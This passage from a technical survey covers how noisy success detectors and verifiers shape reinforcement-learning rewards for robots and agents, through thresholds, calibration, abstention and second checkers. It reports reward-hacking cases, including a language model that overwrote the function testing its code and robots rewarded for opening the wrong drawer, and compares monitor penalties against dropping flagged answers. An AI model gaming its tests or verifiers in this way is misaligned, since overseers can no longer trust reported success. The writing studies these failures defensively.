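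Zhou and colleagues compared finished models and did not train any of them against the verifier, so the fall does not show what happens when a policy learns from a verifier's rewards.

Precision can hide such a change because a stronger policy also fails less often. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer. When 20% of the policy's answers are correct, a false-positive rate of 0.32 gives a precision of 44%. When 80% are correct, a false-positive rate of 0.83 gives 83%. Someone who tracked only precision would think the verifier had improved, although J had fallen from 0.68 to 0.17.

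Recall can also change, because it depends on task difficulty. In the same study, Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a policy moves on to harder instructions during training, the detector's recall may fall even if neither the detector nor the older instructions change.

Evidence from training itself is limited and comes from language models. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of wrong verdicts among the criteria the judge newly counted as met grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend, and the share of false positives stayed the same in Zhang's experiment with weak Python tests. Gupta and Joshi regard worsening errors as a hypothesis for checkers that compare an answer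 with a known solution.

### Calibration

Many detectors produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. The score is calibrated if it matches how often episodes succeed, so that nine in ten episodes with a score of 0.9 are true successes. To check calibration, the engineer sorts the labeled episodes into score bands and measures the gap between the average score in each band and the share of episodes that succeeded. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of episodes in each band. Each band needs many labels, because even if 45 of 50 episodes with scores near 0.9 succeeded, the true share could still be anywhere from 79% to 96%. When the gaps follow a clear pattern, the engineer can fit a curve that converts scores into observed success rates.

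A calibrated detector isn't necessarily a good one. A detector that gave every red-block episode a score of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling successes from failures. A useful score can also be badly calibrated. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are unreliable when asked to write down a number, so they measured the probability that a model would answer "True" when asked whether a video showed the completed task. For successful videos this probability was typically about 19%, and with the wrong instruction it fell to about 0.6%. The gap is informative, but 19% is far too low as an estimate of the chance of success for videos that did succeed.

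Calibration on a test set may not carry over to training, even if the detector's scores for successes and for failures have the same distributions as before. When only the base rate changes, the new odds of success at a given score are the old odds multiplied by

(new base rate / (1 − new base rate)) / (old base rate / (1 − old base rate)).

If a score of 0.9 is calibrated on a test set that is half successes, the odds of success at that score are 9 to 1. At a base rate of 5%, the odds fall to 9 to 19, so only 32% of episodes with that score succeed.

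Checking the detector on the current policy's episodes avoids this problem, but further training can create another. If training only made high-scoring episodes more frequent, the detector would stay calibrated on a single instruction, because successes and failures with the same score would become more frequent by the same factor. This is why the red-block detector's precision stays at 30% even as its false-positive rate rises. But a real policy also learns new behavior. Suppose one episode in 1,000 ends with the block in a position that the detector wrongly scores at 0.95. A random sample of 200 episodes has an 82% chance of missing this failure, so the calibration curve would probably not reflect it. If the policy learns to repeat it, most scores of 0.95 could come from failures. The faucet test by Liu and colleagues showed how unreliable verdicts can become in unfamiliar positions. Choosing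 which of these new states to label for retraining the detector is a separate task.

### What to disclose

In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol for language-model training. They found no training studies of detectors for agents, so the right-hand column lists their main items adapted to such studies.

| The protocol | For an agent |
|---|---|
| The detector's identity, version and settings | The prompt, threshold, camera views and choice of frames |
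| Both error rates, or J, with intervals, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training | All four counts, the sampling method, and whether labelers knew the verdicts |
| A trusted reward alongside the training reward | True success from human labels or the simulator's record |
| The final and best versions of the policy, with variation between runs | The number of evaluation attempts for each |
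| Results by category | Results by instruction, including wrong-object failures |
| Tests with inputs designed to fool the detector | The same videos paired with wrong instructions |
| A comparison run with random rewards | The same, with an equal number of episodes |
| The detector's verdicts and the code | Recordings of the labeled episodes |

A detector's settings matter because changing them can affect its error rates as much as replacing the detector would. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers, each written in a different form. Comparing the detector with random rewards helps avoid crediting it for improvement that would have happened anyway. In one study they cite, random rewards raised a language model's math score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. That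 result did not carry over to other model families, and its cause is still disputed.

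## Setting a high threshold for success

An engineer can use labeled episodes from the current policy to choose the detector's threshold. Raising the threshold is the easiest way to make the detector more cautious, because it takes no new model and almost no extra computation. A higher threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so recall and the false-positive rate both fall or stay the same. Precision rises only if the higher threshold removes a larger share of the false positives than of the true positives.

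### Requiring a more confident "yes"

*VLAW* recorded a robot arm's attempts at five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks and drawing a circle on a whiteboard. It used the recordings to improve a video model that predicts what the arm's cameras would show after each action. Each round of training generated 500 simulated attempts per task, and a vision-language model judged which had succeeded. The policy then learned to imitate the accepted attempts and the real successes.

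When the researchers asked the vision-language model for a plain yes or no, it was too optimistic. They therefore looked at the probability it gave to "yes" and required more than 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 attempts that they had labeled by hand:

| | Plain yes or no | "Yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted successes | 15 | 10 |
| Missed successes | 7 | 12 |
| False positives | 8 | 2 |
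| Rejected failures | 10 | 16 |
| Recall | 68% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 44% | 11% |
| Precision | 65% | 83% |
| J | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The higher threshold removed six of the eight false positives and five of the fifteen accepted successes. J also rose, because those six were a larger share of the 18 failures (33%) than the five were of the 22 successes (23%).

Forty attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate is 25–66% with the plain question and 3–33% with the threshold. The precision of 83% also depends on the sample, in which 55% of the attempts succeeded. The starting policy drew a circle successfully in only 22% of its trials. If the error rates were the same for that task, the threshold would raise precision from 30% to 54%, so nearly half of the accepted drawings would still be failures.

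Because of the lost recall, the researchers had to generate 1.5 times as many attempts to get the same number of accepted successes. The extra attempts are a small burden in a video model but a large one on a physical robot. A missed success also does less harm in this kind of training than in group-relative training. Here the policy just doesn't imitate the attempt, but in group-relative training, a missed success gets a negative advantage if its group contains a rewarded episode, which makes the policy less likely to repeat it.

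After two rounds, the average success rate had risen from 46% to 87%. A policy that imitated only real successes reached 75%. The researchers did not train a policy with the plain yes-or-no detector, so it is unclear how much the threshold contributed.

A filter for imitation can also be too strict. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) discusses policies that imitate only episodes whose total reward exceeds a cutoff. Earlier researchers had found that a very high cutoff can lower average performance, because the top episodes may result more from luck than from good choices. This finding concerns total reward, not a detector's confidence, but an engineer who adds up a detector's points for progress could have the same problem.

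### Choosing from labeled episodes

Suppose the engineer has scores and true labels for 1,000 red-block episodes, 50 of which succeeded. The counts below are invented, but the rows for thresholds 0.5 and 0.9 match the lenient and strict detectors compared earlier.

| Threshold | Accepted successes | False positives | Recall | Precision | Groups of eight with a rewarded success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
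| 0.5 | 40 | 95 | 80% | 30% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 32 | 38 | 64% | 46% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 20 | about 5 | 40% | 81% | 15% |
| 0.98 | 5 | 4 | 10% | 56% | 4% |

Each increase in the threshold loses more successes and removes fewer false positives than the one before. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 loses 8 successes and removes 57 false positives. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 loses 12 and removes about 33, and going from 0.9 to 0.98 loses 15 and removes one. The last increase lowers precision because the detector gives the remaining failures very high scores.

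An engineer can choose the threshold by fixing the recall. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) describes a procedure in which the engineer takes the highest threshold that still accepts a desired share of successes, then uses separate failures and near misses to measure how many false positives remain. If exploitation is the main worry, fixing the false-positive rate makes more sense. The engineer decides how many false positives are tolerable, takes the lowest threshold that stays within that limit, and checks whether the agent still gets enough reward to learn from. In the red-block example, a limit of 0.5% gives a threshold of 0.9. If no threshold within the limit leaves enough reward, the detector has to improve.

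The engineer should choose the threshold on one set of episodes and measure its errors on another. A threshold set just above the highest-scoring failure will produce no false positives in that sample, however bad the detector is. Even in a sample of 950 failures, five false positives are compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. If the recall estimate is right, the precision could be anywhere from 63% to 90%.

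The labels must use the same definition of success as the reward. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), an episode counts as a success if the robot meets the condition at any moment, so lifting an object briefly is enough. In *VLAW*, success depends on the final state or a short period after the last action. If the labels and the detector use different definitions, some of the detector's apparent errors will come from that difference.

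As the policy improves, the engineer can lower the threshold. Once half of the red-block episodes succeed, a threshold of 0.7 gives a precision of 94% and rewards 64% of the successes instead of 40%. This assumes that the detector's error rates have stayed the same, so the engineer needs fresh labels to justify the change.

### Thresholds that apply at every moment

Many robot systems run the detector throughout an episode. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained a robot arm on four insertion tasks, including pushing a memory module into its slot. At each time step, an image classifier scored the view from the wrist cameras, and the robot earned a reward of 1 if the score was above 0.85. Liang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6 for online training with Robometer and ended the episode as soon as the score passed it.

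Repeated checks give the detector more chances to make a mistake. If each check of a failing episode had a 0.1% chance of a false positive, and the checks were independent, 14% of failing episodes would have at least one false positive after 150 checks. Neighboring images look alike, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the false-positive rate for single images can still greatly understate the rate for whole episodes. To calibrate such a detector, the engineer should choose the threshold using the highest score from each labeled episode.

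Johannsmeier and Narang trained a separate classifier for each task on about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of other states. Besides setting a high threshold, they deliberately included states that looked almost right, such as a part that was only partly inserted or was touching the wrong slot. They think these examples make the reward considerably more reliable. The final policies succeeded in 98–100% of trials, but they give no error rates for the classifiers and compare no other thresholds, so their result doesn't show that 0.85 was the best choice. The robot also had 20 demonstrations per task and a person who corrected it during training, which made the sparse reward easier to learn from.

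The number itself means little outside its own system. A score of 0.85 from one detector can be weaker evidence than 0.6 from another.

### The BiMI reward

Huang and colleagues built a more elaborate reward around a threshold. Their agents work through a list of instructions, and the detector scores how well recent behavior matches the current instruction. In the methods the researchers set out to improve, an agent repeatedly earned rewards for high similarity until its total for that instruction reached 2.0, then moved on to the next instruction. An agent could therefore collect a lot of reward by staying in a place where the detector wrongly gave high scores.

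Their replacement, BiMI (short for binary mutual information), is

reward = max(fulfilled − frequency, 0).

The term "fulfilled" is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. A near miss therefore gets no reward, whereas a reward based on similarity would be almost as high for a near miss as for a success. Huang and colleagues set the threshold at a quantile of the detector's scores on known successes, so that about 90% of successes should pass.

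The agent can earn this reward only once per instruction, after which the next instruction becomes the current one. This limits the reward an agent can gain from a single mistake. But a false positive also moves the agent to the next instruction. If the detector mistakes a fall for climbing down a ladder, the agent receives the reward for falling and can no longer earn it by climbing down.

"Frequency" is the share of time steps at which the detector counted the instruction as fulfilled, averaged over episodes from the previous version of the policy. If the detector counted "climb the ladder" as fulfilled at 60% of time steps, the reward for that instruction drops from 1 to 0.4, but at 1% of time steps it only drops to 0.99. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the reward from becoming negative when the agent hasn't fulfilled the instruction.

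The deduction is based on the assumption that a constant signal is probably wrong. But it applies to frequent successes as well as frequent errors, and it has little effect on an error that is still rare. If the policy starts to exploit the error, the deduction grows only after the behavior has spread.

The deduction would also have no effect in ordinary group-relative training with one instruction per group. It multiplies every positive reward in the group by the same number, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that number. If only one episode in a group of eight is rewarded, its advantage is about +2.6 whether the reward is 1 or 0.4. Huang and colleagues used PPO, a different training method, and added the detector's reward to the game's own, so the size of the reward mattered.

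### What the calibration guarantees

The quantile method comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that turn scores into decisions with a known error rate. Suppose the engineer has scores for 50 successes and is willing to miss 10% of future ones. The engineer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. A new success from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the 51 possible places in the ranking, so it falls below the threshold with probability 5/51, or just under 10%. In general, if the threshold is the k-th lowest of n scores, the chance of missing a new success is k/(n + 1).

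That figure is an average over many possible calibration sets. With a single set of 50, the true share of missed successes could easily be between 3% and 19%.

The calculation uses no failures, so it limits missed successes but not false positives. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy the same guarantee, but it would accept about 90% of both successes and failures, and J would be 0. One of the three detectors that Huang and colleagues calibrated for Minigrid was almost as bad. All three had a recall of 96–98%, and two had a precision of 70% and 73%, but the third had a precision of only 17%. That precision and the detector's reported accuracy imply that it accepted roughly nine in ten failures. Huang and colleagues did not use it to train agents.

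BiMI's published pseudocode sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the success scores, which would reject about 90% of successes. The stated guarantee requires the 10th percentile, and the recalls of 95–98% that Huang and colleagues report also fit a low threshold much better than a high one. The threshold is therefore more lenient than its description as a "high confidence threshold" suggests, and anyone copying the method should check which percentile they use.

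To limit false positives instead, the engineer can apply the same reasoning to failures. If the threshold is just above the highest score among 199 failures, a new failure from the same source has at most a 1/200, or 0.5%, chance of passing. This is also an average, and a weaker guarantee than 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.5%, which requires about 600 failures with no false positives. Recall is then the fraction of successes that score above the threshold.

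Both versions assume that new episodes resemble the calibration set. Huang and colleagues took their labeled examples from expert play and route-planning programs, but a learning agent goes to places that experts don't. They think this difference explains why agents did poorly even when their detectors had looked accurate in tests.

The right threshold can depend on the length of an episode. In *OSReward* (2026), eight models judged computer-use agents from the last five screenshots. Their false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 once episodes were longer than 16 steps. The screenshots no longer held enough evidence that the whole task was done. A threshold calibrated on short episodes would probably accept too many failed long ones. Calibrating separately by length would reveal the problem, but showing the judges earlier screenshots would do more to solve it.

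### Results in three games

Huang and colleagues tested BiMI with their one-frame and several-frame detectors. The rows marked "threshold" combine the threshold with the one-time reward, and "full BiMI" adds the deduction for frequency. Higher scores are better.

| Reward added to the game's own | *Montezuma* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
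| One-frame detector | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| One frame, threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| One frame, full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| One frame, full BiMI and bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Several-frame detector | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Several frames, threshold | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| Several frames, full BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Several frames, full BiMI and bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

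The threshold made the clearest difference in Minigrid. With the threshold and a one-time reward, agents with the one-frame detector scored 31.2 instead of 12.4, which was higher than the 24.9 scored by agents without a detector. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the score went from 0.142 to 0.137, a change within the variation between runs. Huang and colleagues attribute the small gains in that game to the sparser reward, since BiMI doesn't help an agent that rarely reaches a rewarded state.

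Huang and colleagues report that BiMI improved on the original reward by an average of 67% with the one-frame detector, but that baseline uses the same detector carelessly. Most of the average comes from Minigrid, where the original reward did especially badly. For a team deciding whether to use a detector at all, the exploration bonus is a more relevant baseline because it needs no detector. BiMI without the bonus did worse than the bonus alone in all three games.

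In *Montezuma's Revenge*, combining BiMI with the bonus beat the bonus alone by 53% with one frame and 60% with several. The agents also learned more reliably to grab the key in the first room, one of the hardest steps. In Minigrid, the combination scored 57.7 and 56.2, against 55.5 for the bonus alone. These differences are roughly no larger than the variation between runs, so the detector added little. But the more cautious reward did avoid the harm done by the original one-frame reward, which had lowered the bonus's score to 17.3.

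Every version of the detector harmed agents' performance in Crafter. The best combination reached 13.1, compared with 16.8 for agents with no added reward. The deduction for frequency made the results worse because agents in Crafter must eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and BiMI penalizes that repetition. The fixed list of instructions also suited the game poorly, which no threshold can correct.

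These experiments don't show which threshold works best, because Huang and colleagues aimed for 90% recall throughout. They also introduced the threshold and the one-time reward together, so some or all of the gain in Minigrid could have come from rewarding the agent only once.

### Confident errors

A threshold removes the detector's low-confidence errors, but a failure that scores 0.99 still passes a threshold of 0.9 and earns the same reward as a success. In the red-block table, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.98 leaves four high-scoring failures and only five successes. If those errors are repeatable and training is strong, the true success rate approaches the initial precision, which is 81% at a threshold of 0.9 but only 56% at 0.98.

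A score can also be high because the detector made an error. When good outcomes are rare, many of the top-scoring candidates are ordinary ones that the detector has badly overrated. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) demonstrates this without any training. A robot policy proposes N actions, and a verifier picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Picking the best of 75 is similar to setting a threshold that only one candidate in 75 can pass.

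With a perfect verifier, considering more candidates raised the rate of safe task completion from 43.8% to 49.8% across 60 cases. With a noisy verifier, the robot completed a soda-handover task 50% of the time when it considered 5 candidates and 10% of the time when it considered 75. In a frying pan task, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true reward of the chosen actions fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014. The researchers chose these two tasks because they showed the effect strongly. Training adds another risk, because the policy can learn to more often produce the behavior that the verifier overrates.

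The drawer task in *CriticHack* shows that a detector can have a good overall score and still make confident errors. A common measure of a detector is its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Robometer's AUC was 0.93 on the recorded robot attempts that Chen and colleagues used, and 0.85 on the drawer policy's own episodes. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with episodes in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, the AUC was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

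The overall AUC of 0.85 looks good because most failures are easy to recognize. It is a weighted average of 0.54 against wrong-drawer failures, which made up about 17% of failures, and about 0.91 against the others. In a second set of episodes, which included some from trained policies, a success outscored a wrong-drawer failure in only 37% of pairs. Raising the threshold there tends to remove successes faster than wrong-drawer failures.

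Luo and colleagues also examined the threshold of 0.6 from Robometer's published training method. In the drawer task, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed it, compared with 73% of successes. They then trained policies with that method, which also rewards predicted progress and applies a small penalty for each step. The success rate rose by 5.7 percentage points, and the rate of wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.1.

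Changing the images the detector saw helped. Luo and colleagues redrew each episode so that every object not named in the instruction stayed in its starting position, then had Robometer score the new images. If the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the new images showed that drawer where it had started, so opening it no longer looked like progress. Training with these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, almost the same as training with the simulator's own record. The redrawing took place in simulation, but the benefit carried over to the physical arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials after this training, compared with 24.2% after training on the original images.

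## Letting the detector abstain

A single threshold treats a doubtful episode as a failure, even if the attempt worked. A detector that can abstain can return success, failure or unsure. The engineer has to decide when the detector should abstain and what the training algorithm should do with the unsure episodes.

### When to give no verdict

Statisticians call this classification with a reject option, where "reject" means declining to decide. The standard method, Chow's rule, picks the response with the lowest expected loss. Let p be the probability that an episode succeeded, and suppose that a wrong verdict has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c. Calling the episode a success then has an expected loss of 1 − p, and calling it a failure has an expected loss of p. If c is below 0.5, the detector should therefore answer "success" when p is above 1 − c, "failure" when p is below c,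 and "unsure" in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the detector abstains between 0.2 and 0.8. If c is 0.5 or more, abstaining never has a lower expected loss than choosing the more likely verdict.

The same reasoning works when one error is worse than the other. If the penalty is 5 for a false positive, 1 for a missed success and 0.2 for abstaining, "success" requires p above 0.96, while "failure" still requires p below 0.2.

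Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. A well-calibrated detector can lose its calibration during training, and Chow's rule, like a single threshold, doesn't catch confident errors.

Two numbers describe a detector that abstains: its coverage, which is the share of episodes it decides, and its error rate on those episodes. Suppose the red-block detector accepts scores above 0.9, rejects scores below 0.5 and abstains in between. With the counts from the earlier threshold table, 1,000 episodes divide as follows:

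| Verdict | True successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 5 |
| Unsure | 20 | 90 |
| Failure | 10 | 855 |

The detector decides 89% of the episodes and gets 1.7% of those wrong. With a single threshold, the error rate would be 10.5% at 0.5 and 3.5% at 0.9. But the 1.7% is low mainly because most episodes are obvious failures. Among the accepted episodes, which earn the reward, 20% are false positives, the same as with a single threshold of 0.9. Abstaining has changed only what the engineer can do with the 110 episodes whose scores fall in the middle.

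### Four treatments in a group of eight

Suppose the detector accepts two episodes in a group of eight, rejects four and abstains on two. The table shows the group's average reward and each episode's advantage under different ways of handling the two abstentions. The partial reward of 0.18 matches the share of abstained red-block episodes that actually succeeded. The last row assumes that a more expensive checker finds that one of the two succeeded and the other failed.

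| Treatment of the unsure pair | Average reward | Accepted | Unsure | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Drop from the update | 0.33 | +1.41 | none | −0.71 |
| Partial reward of 0.5 | 0.375 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Partial reward of 0.18 | 0.295 | +1.70 | −0.28 | −0.71 |
| Costlier checker | 0.375 | +1.29 | +1.29 and −0.77 | −0.77 |

If unsure episodes get zero reward, the algorithm pushes the policy away from them as strongly as from clear failures. Dropping them removes that push. It also raises the group's average reward, so the algorithm pushes the policy less strongly toward accepted episodes and more strongly away from rejected ones.

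A partial reward can make unsure episodes more or less likely. In this group, they become more likely whenever their reward is above one third, the average reward of the six decided episodes. A reward of 0.5 therefore reinforces behavior that fails 82% of the time in the red-block task, even though 0.5 seems neutral.

Partial rewards have a bigger problem when a group contains no accepted episode. If two episodes are unsure and six are rejected, each unsure episode gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the partial reward is 0.5 or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reward's size. With the red-block counts, about 50% of groups would have an unsure episode but no accepted one, and 18% would have an accepted one. In most of the groups that change the policy, only unsure episodes would then earn a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out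 the division, so a small partial reward would produce only a small advantage.

The choice between dropping episodes where the detector abstains and giving them zero reward depends on how the detector treats a behavior over many episodes. Suppose it accepts a block behind the drawer 10% of the time and abstains the other 90%. If those abstentions are dropped, the behavior enters training only with a full reward, so training never discourages it. With zero reward, the behavior earns 0.1 on average, and training starts to discourage it once the group average rises above 0.1. Zero reward would eventually suppress an unusual but genuine success in the same way, while dropping would protect it.

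### Dropping or penalizing

*Steering RL Training* compared similar choices by training a 4-billion-parameter language model on programming problems. A loophole in the environment let the model replace the function that tested its code. Without countermeasures, the trained model exploited the loophole on about 79% of test problems. The researchers then added a monitor that flagged suspected exploits. In some runs they dropped the flagged answers from the update, and in others they subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. The penalty gave a flagged exploit the same reward as an ordinary wrong answer, much like the zero-reward treatment above.

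The experiments tested a perfect monitor, versions of it degraded to 90% and 70% accuracy, a classifier reading the model's internal activations, and a language-model judge. Each setting had three runs. With the perfect monitor, exploitation fell to about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with dropping. Across all the monitors, exploitation rose above 20% in four runs with dropping and in one with penalties. But at the same monitor accuracy, the share of problems solved was 2.3 percentage points higher with dropping than with penalties (95% interval 0.3–4.3). Penalties can discourage good code that the monitor flags by mistake.

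Both methods could fail through too few or too weak corrections. In one run, the monitor flagged more than half of the answers, and dropping them left such a small batch that the remaining exploits dominated the update. In a run with penalties, the monitor caught 90% of exploits. Those earned 0.5 for correct formatting, and the rest earned 3.5, so the average exploit earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

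An honest wrong answer received a reward of only 0.5, so exploiting the loophole still brought a higher reward on average. The researchers calculate that raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered that average to −0.1, but would also have punished wrongly flagged answers more.

These results support penalizing episodes that are probably exploits. They apply less to episodes that are merely unclear, because a flagged answer came with specific evidence of cheating. Language-model answers cut off by a length limit are more like unclear episodes, and they resemble agent episodes that run out of time. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that dropping such answers helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

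### Predicting the effect of an update

The engineer can also test whether learning from a doubtful experience would make the policy worse. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an agent that first learns a model of the reward from examples without exploits. When a later reward differs enough from the model's prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent for the same number of updates, one with the new step and one without it. It then runs both policies and scores them with the agent's current estimates of present and future reward. If including the step lowers the score, the method discards the step.

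In one test, an agent has to move a box up, but a faulty button gives a bonus of 5, and collecting it repeatedly means moving the box down. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. The new method predicts that learning from the bonus would produce a policy that moves the box down, so it discards the step.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, with ten runs each. Agents trained with it performed comparably to agents trained on the true reward. In the box task, discarding every surprising reward did worse than the method because some of those rewards were informative. Replacing the discarded rewards with a large punishment did worse than discarding them. The punished steps stayed in the training data and made the copies avoid the exploit, so the comparison no longer showed what the exploit would do.

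The method slowed training by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2 on the robot tasks. Training on a reward model that stayed fixed after the initial examples was simpler, and it matched the agents with the true reward in five of the seven tasks. More importantly for goal detectors, the method needs initial examples without exploits. If the detector already accepts blocks behind the drawer in those examples, the reward model will learn to predict reward for them, and the check won't flag them. The experiments used faulty buttons and sensors, not learned judgments about instructions.

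### Soft weights and hard filters

A weak verdict may be useful as one piece of evidence among several. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) trained language models on math problems without an answer key. The model answered each problem 64 times, the most common answer became the label, and answers that matched it earned a reward. This fails when the most common answer is wrong, so the researchers added a verifier that recomputed each answer with a short program. Answers that passed got extra votes (five in the main ablation), while answers that failed kept their single vote.

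Only 25–39% of the answers that passed were correct, but the weighted vote beat the plain vote in all 15 combinations of model and test. On one set of competition problems, it raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15.8% to 20.8%. A hard filter, which counted only the answers that passed, made results worse.

For example, suppose 30 of the 64 answers are correct and agree with each other, and 10 share the same wrong value. The verifier passes none of the 30 correct answers but two of the 10 wrong ones. With the hard filter, the wrong value wins by two votes to none. If passed answers instead count as five votes and the rest as one, the correct value wins by 30 votes to 18.

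Correct answers were rare, which lowers a verifier's precision even when its verdicts are informative. This verifier's reported accuracy and recall imply a J of roughly 0.2–0.4, so a pass was still evidence that an answer was correct. A verifier with half a billion parameters was too weak even for this role. It often wrote a program that just printed the proposed answer, and the average success rate fell from 15.7% with the plain vote to 14.3% with this smaller verifier.

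The verifier's soft weights influenced which answer became the label, but each answer still received a reward of either 0 or 1, not a partial reward. Robot episodes don't usually have a common answer to vote on, so the result supports combining weak evidence about the same episode more than it supports giving half a reward for an uncertain one.

### Sending doubtful episodes to a costlier checker

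A second checker can decide cases the first is unsure about, but the engineer has to choose which episodes to send it. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a rule-based math checker that often rejected correct answers because of their format or wording. Of about 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. They had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected, and did not recheck those the rules accepted. Average scores on four math tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another, and training took about 6% longer.

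That arrangement suits a checker that rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it would be a poor choice for the lenient red-block detector, which has a threshold of 0.5. Sending all 865 rejected episodes to a perfect second checker would recover 10 successes and leave all 95 false positives. Sending the 135 accepted episodes instead would remove every false positive. Sending only the 110 uncertain ones would save 25 checks but leave the five confident errors. When successes are this rare, checking every episode the detector might reward takes only slightly more work than checking the uncertain ones.

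A good measure of doubt matters more when the detector accepts many episodes. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a critic model repeatedly judges each idea that an agent proposes for machine-learning tasks, and a verifier that uses more resources can establish the true result. On a test set, sending the verifier the 30% of ideas with the least agreement among the critic's verdicts caught about 70% of the critic's errors, while a random 30% would catch about 30%. During training, the verifier received 36.3% of ideas.

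In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on school math, using a second verifier and dropping uncertain updates. The algorithm applied high-scoring updates directly. It sent middling ones to the second verifier while the budget lasted, and dropped them unless both verifiers agreed. It used 41% of the updates, and 7.0% of those pushed the model in the wrong direction. Verification took 16% more resources.

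With random dropping at the same coverage, about 9.6% of the remaining updates were harmful, 2.6 percentage points more than with the selective rule. Per 100 proposed updates, random dropping would therefore reduce the harmful ones from about 9.6 to 3.9, and the selective rule would reduce them to 2.9. Most of the selective rule's reduction came from making fewer updates, which also removed many helpful ones.

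Hu and colleagues also computed a statistical guarantee that the harmful share stayed below 8%. Their formula requires many labels when the observed share is close to the limit. With a harmful share of 7.0% and 41% coverage, 95% confidence would require more than 100,000 labeled updates, even with only one candidate rule. An answer key can supply that many labels for math, but people could hardly do so for a robot. The guarantee also has to be renewed when the policy changes.

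### Abstention in agent training

There are few direct tests on agents, and none of the studies above compares all four treatments on the same agent. The closest case is *VeriCUA*, which trains a judge for computer-use agents. The judge breaks the instruction into checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If no check is violated but some are unresolved, a second model inspects the live application for missing evidence, in at most two rounds. An episode that is still uncertain gets zero reward.

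When the instruction was to add notes to every slide, the trained judge requested a slide without notes, and finding one was enough to show that the instruction had not been followed. An untrained judge requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. Across three benchmarks, training raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's average agreement with the true outcome from 69.6% to 74.1%.

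The researchers then trained the same agent with rewards from different judges. Rewards from the trained judge raised the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four tries by 3.2 percentage points overall (9 of 280 tasks). On tasks involving several applications, which the agent had not trained on, the gain was 5.4 points (4 of 74 tasks). These gains amount to only a few tasks, and they don't isolate the effect of abstaining, because the untrained judge could abstain too. The judge's training also discouraged it from leaving a verdict unresolved, which earned less than a wrong verdict. Under Chow's rule, a detector rewarded this way should always guess in the end.

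*VICT* (2026), a method for language-model agents on long tasks, applies abstention more narrowly. It uses a verifier to adjust the credit for individual steps. When the evidence for a step is missing or ambiguous, the step keeps the episode's ordinary advantage. This avoids discarding data, but it doesn't protect the agent from learning the wrong thing if the episode's overall reward is wrong.

Another option is to keep every verdict and correct for the detector's average error rates. Sumyk and Kosovan subtracted the false-positive rate from each reward and divided the result by J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For the red-block detector, this correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. Their computer-use agents succeeded 5.1 percentage points more often than agents trained on the uncorrected rewards. The correction assumes random errors,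 so it doesn't stop the policy from learning to trigger a particular false positive. Ordinary group-relative training would cancel the correction.

### Losing the hardest and newest tasks

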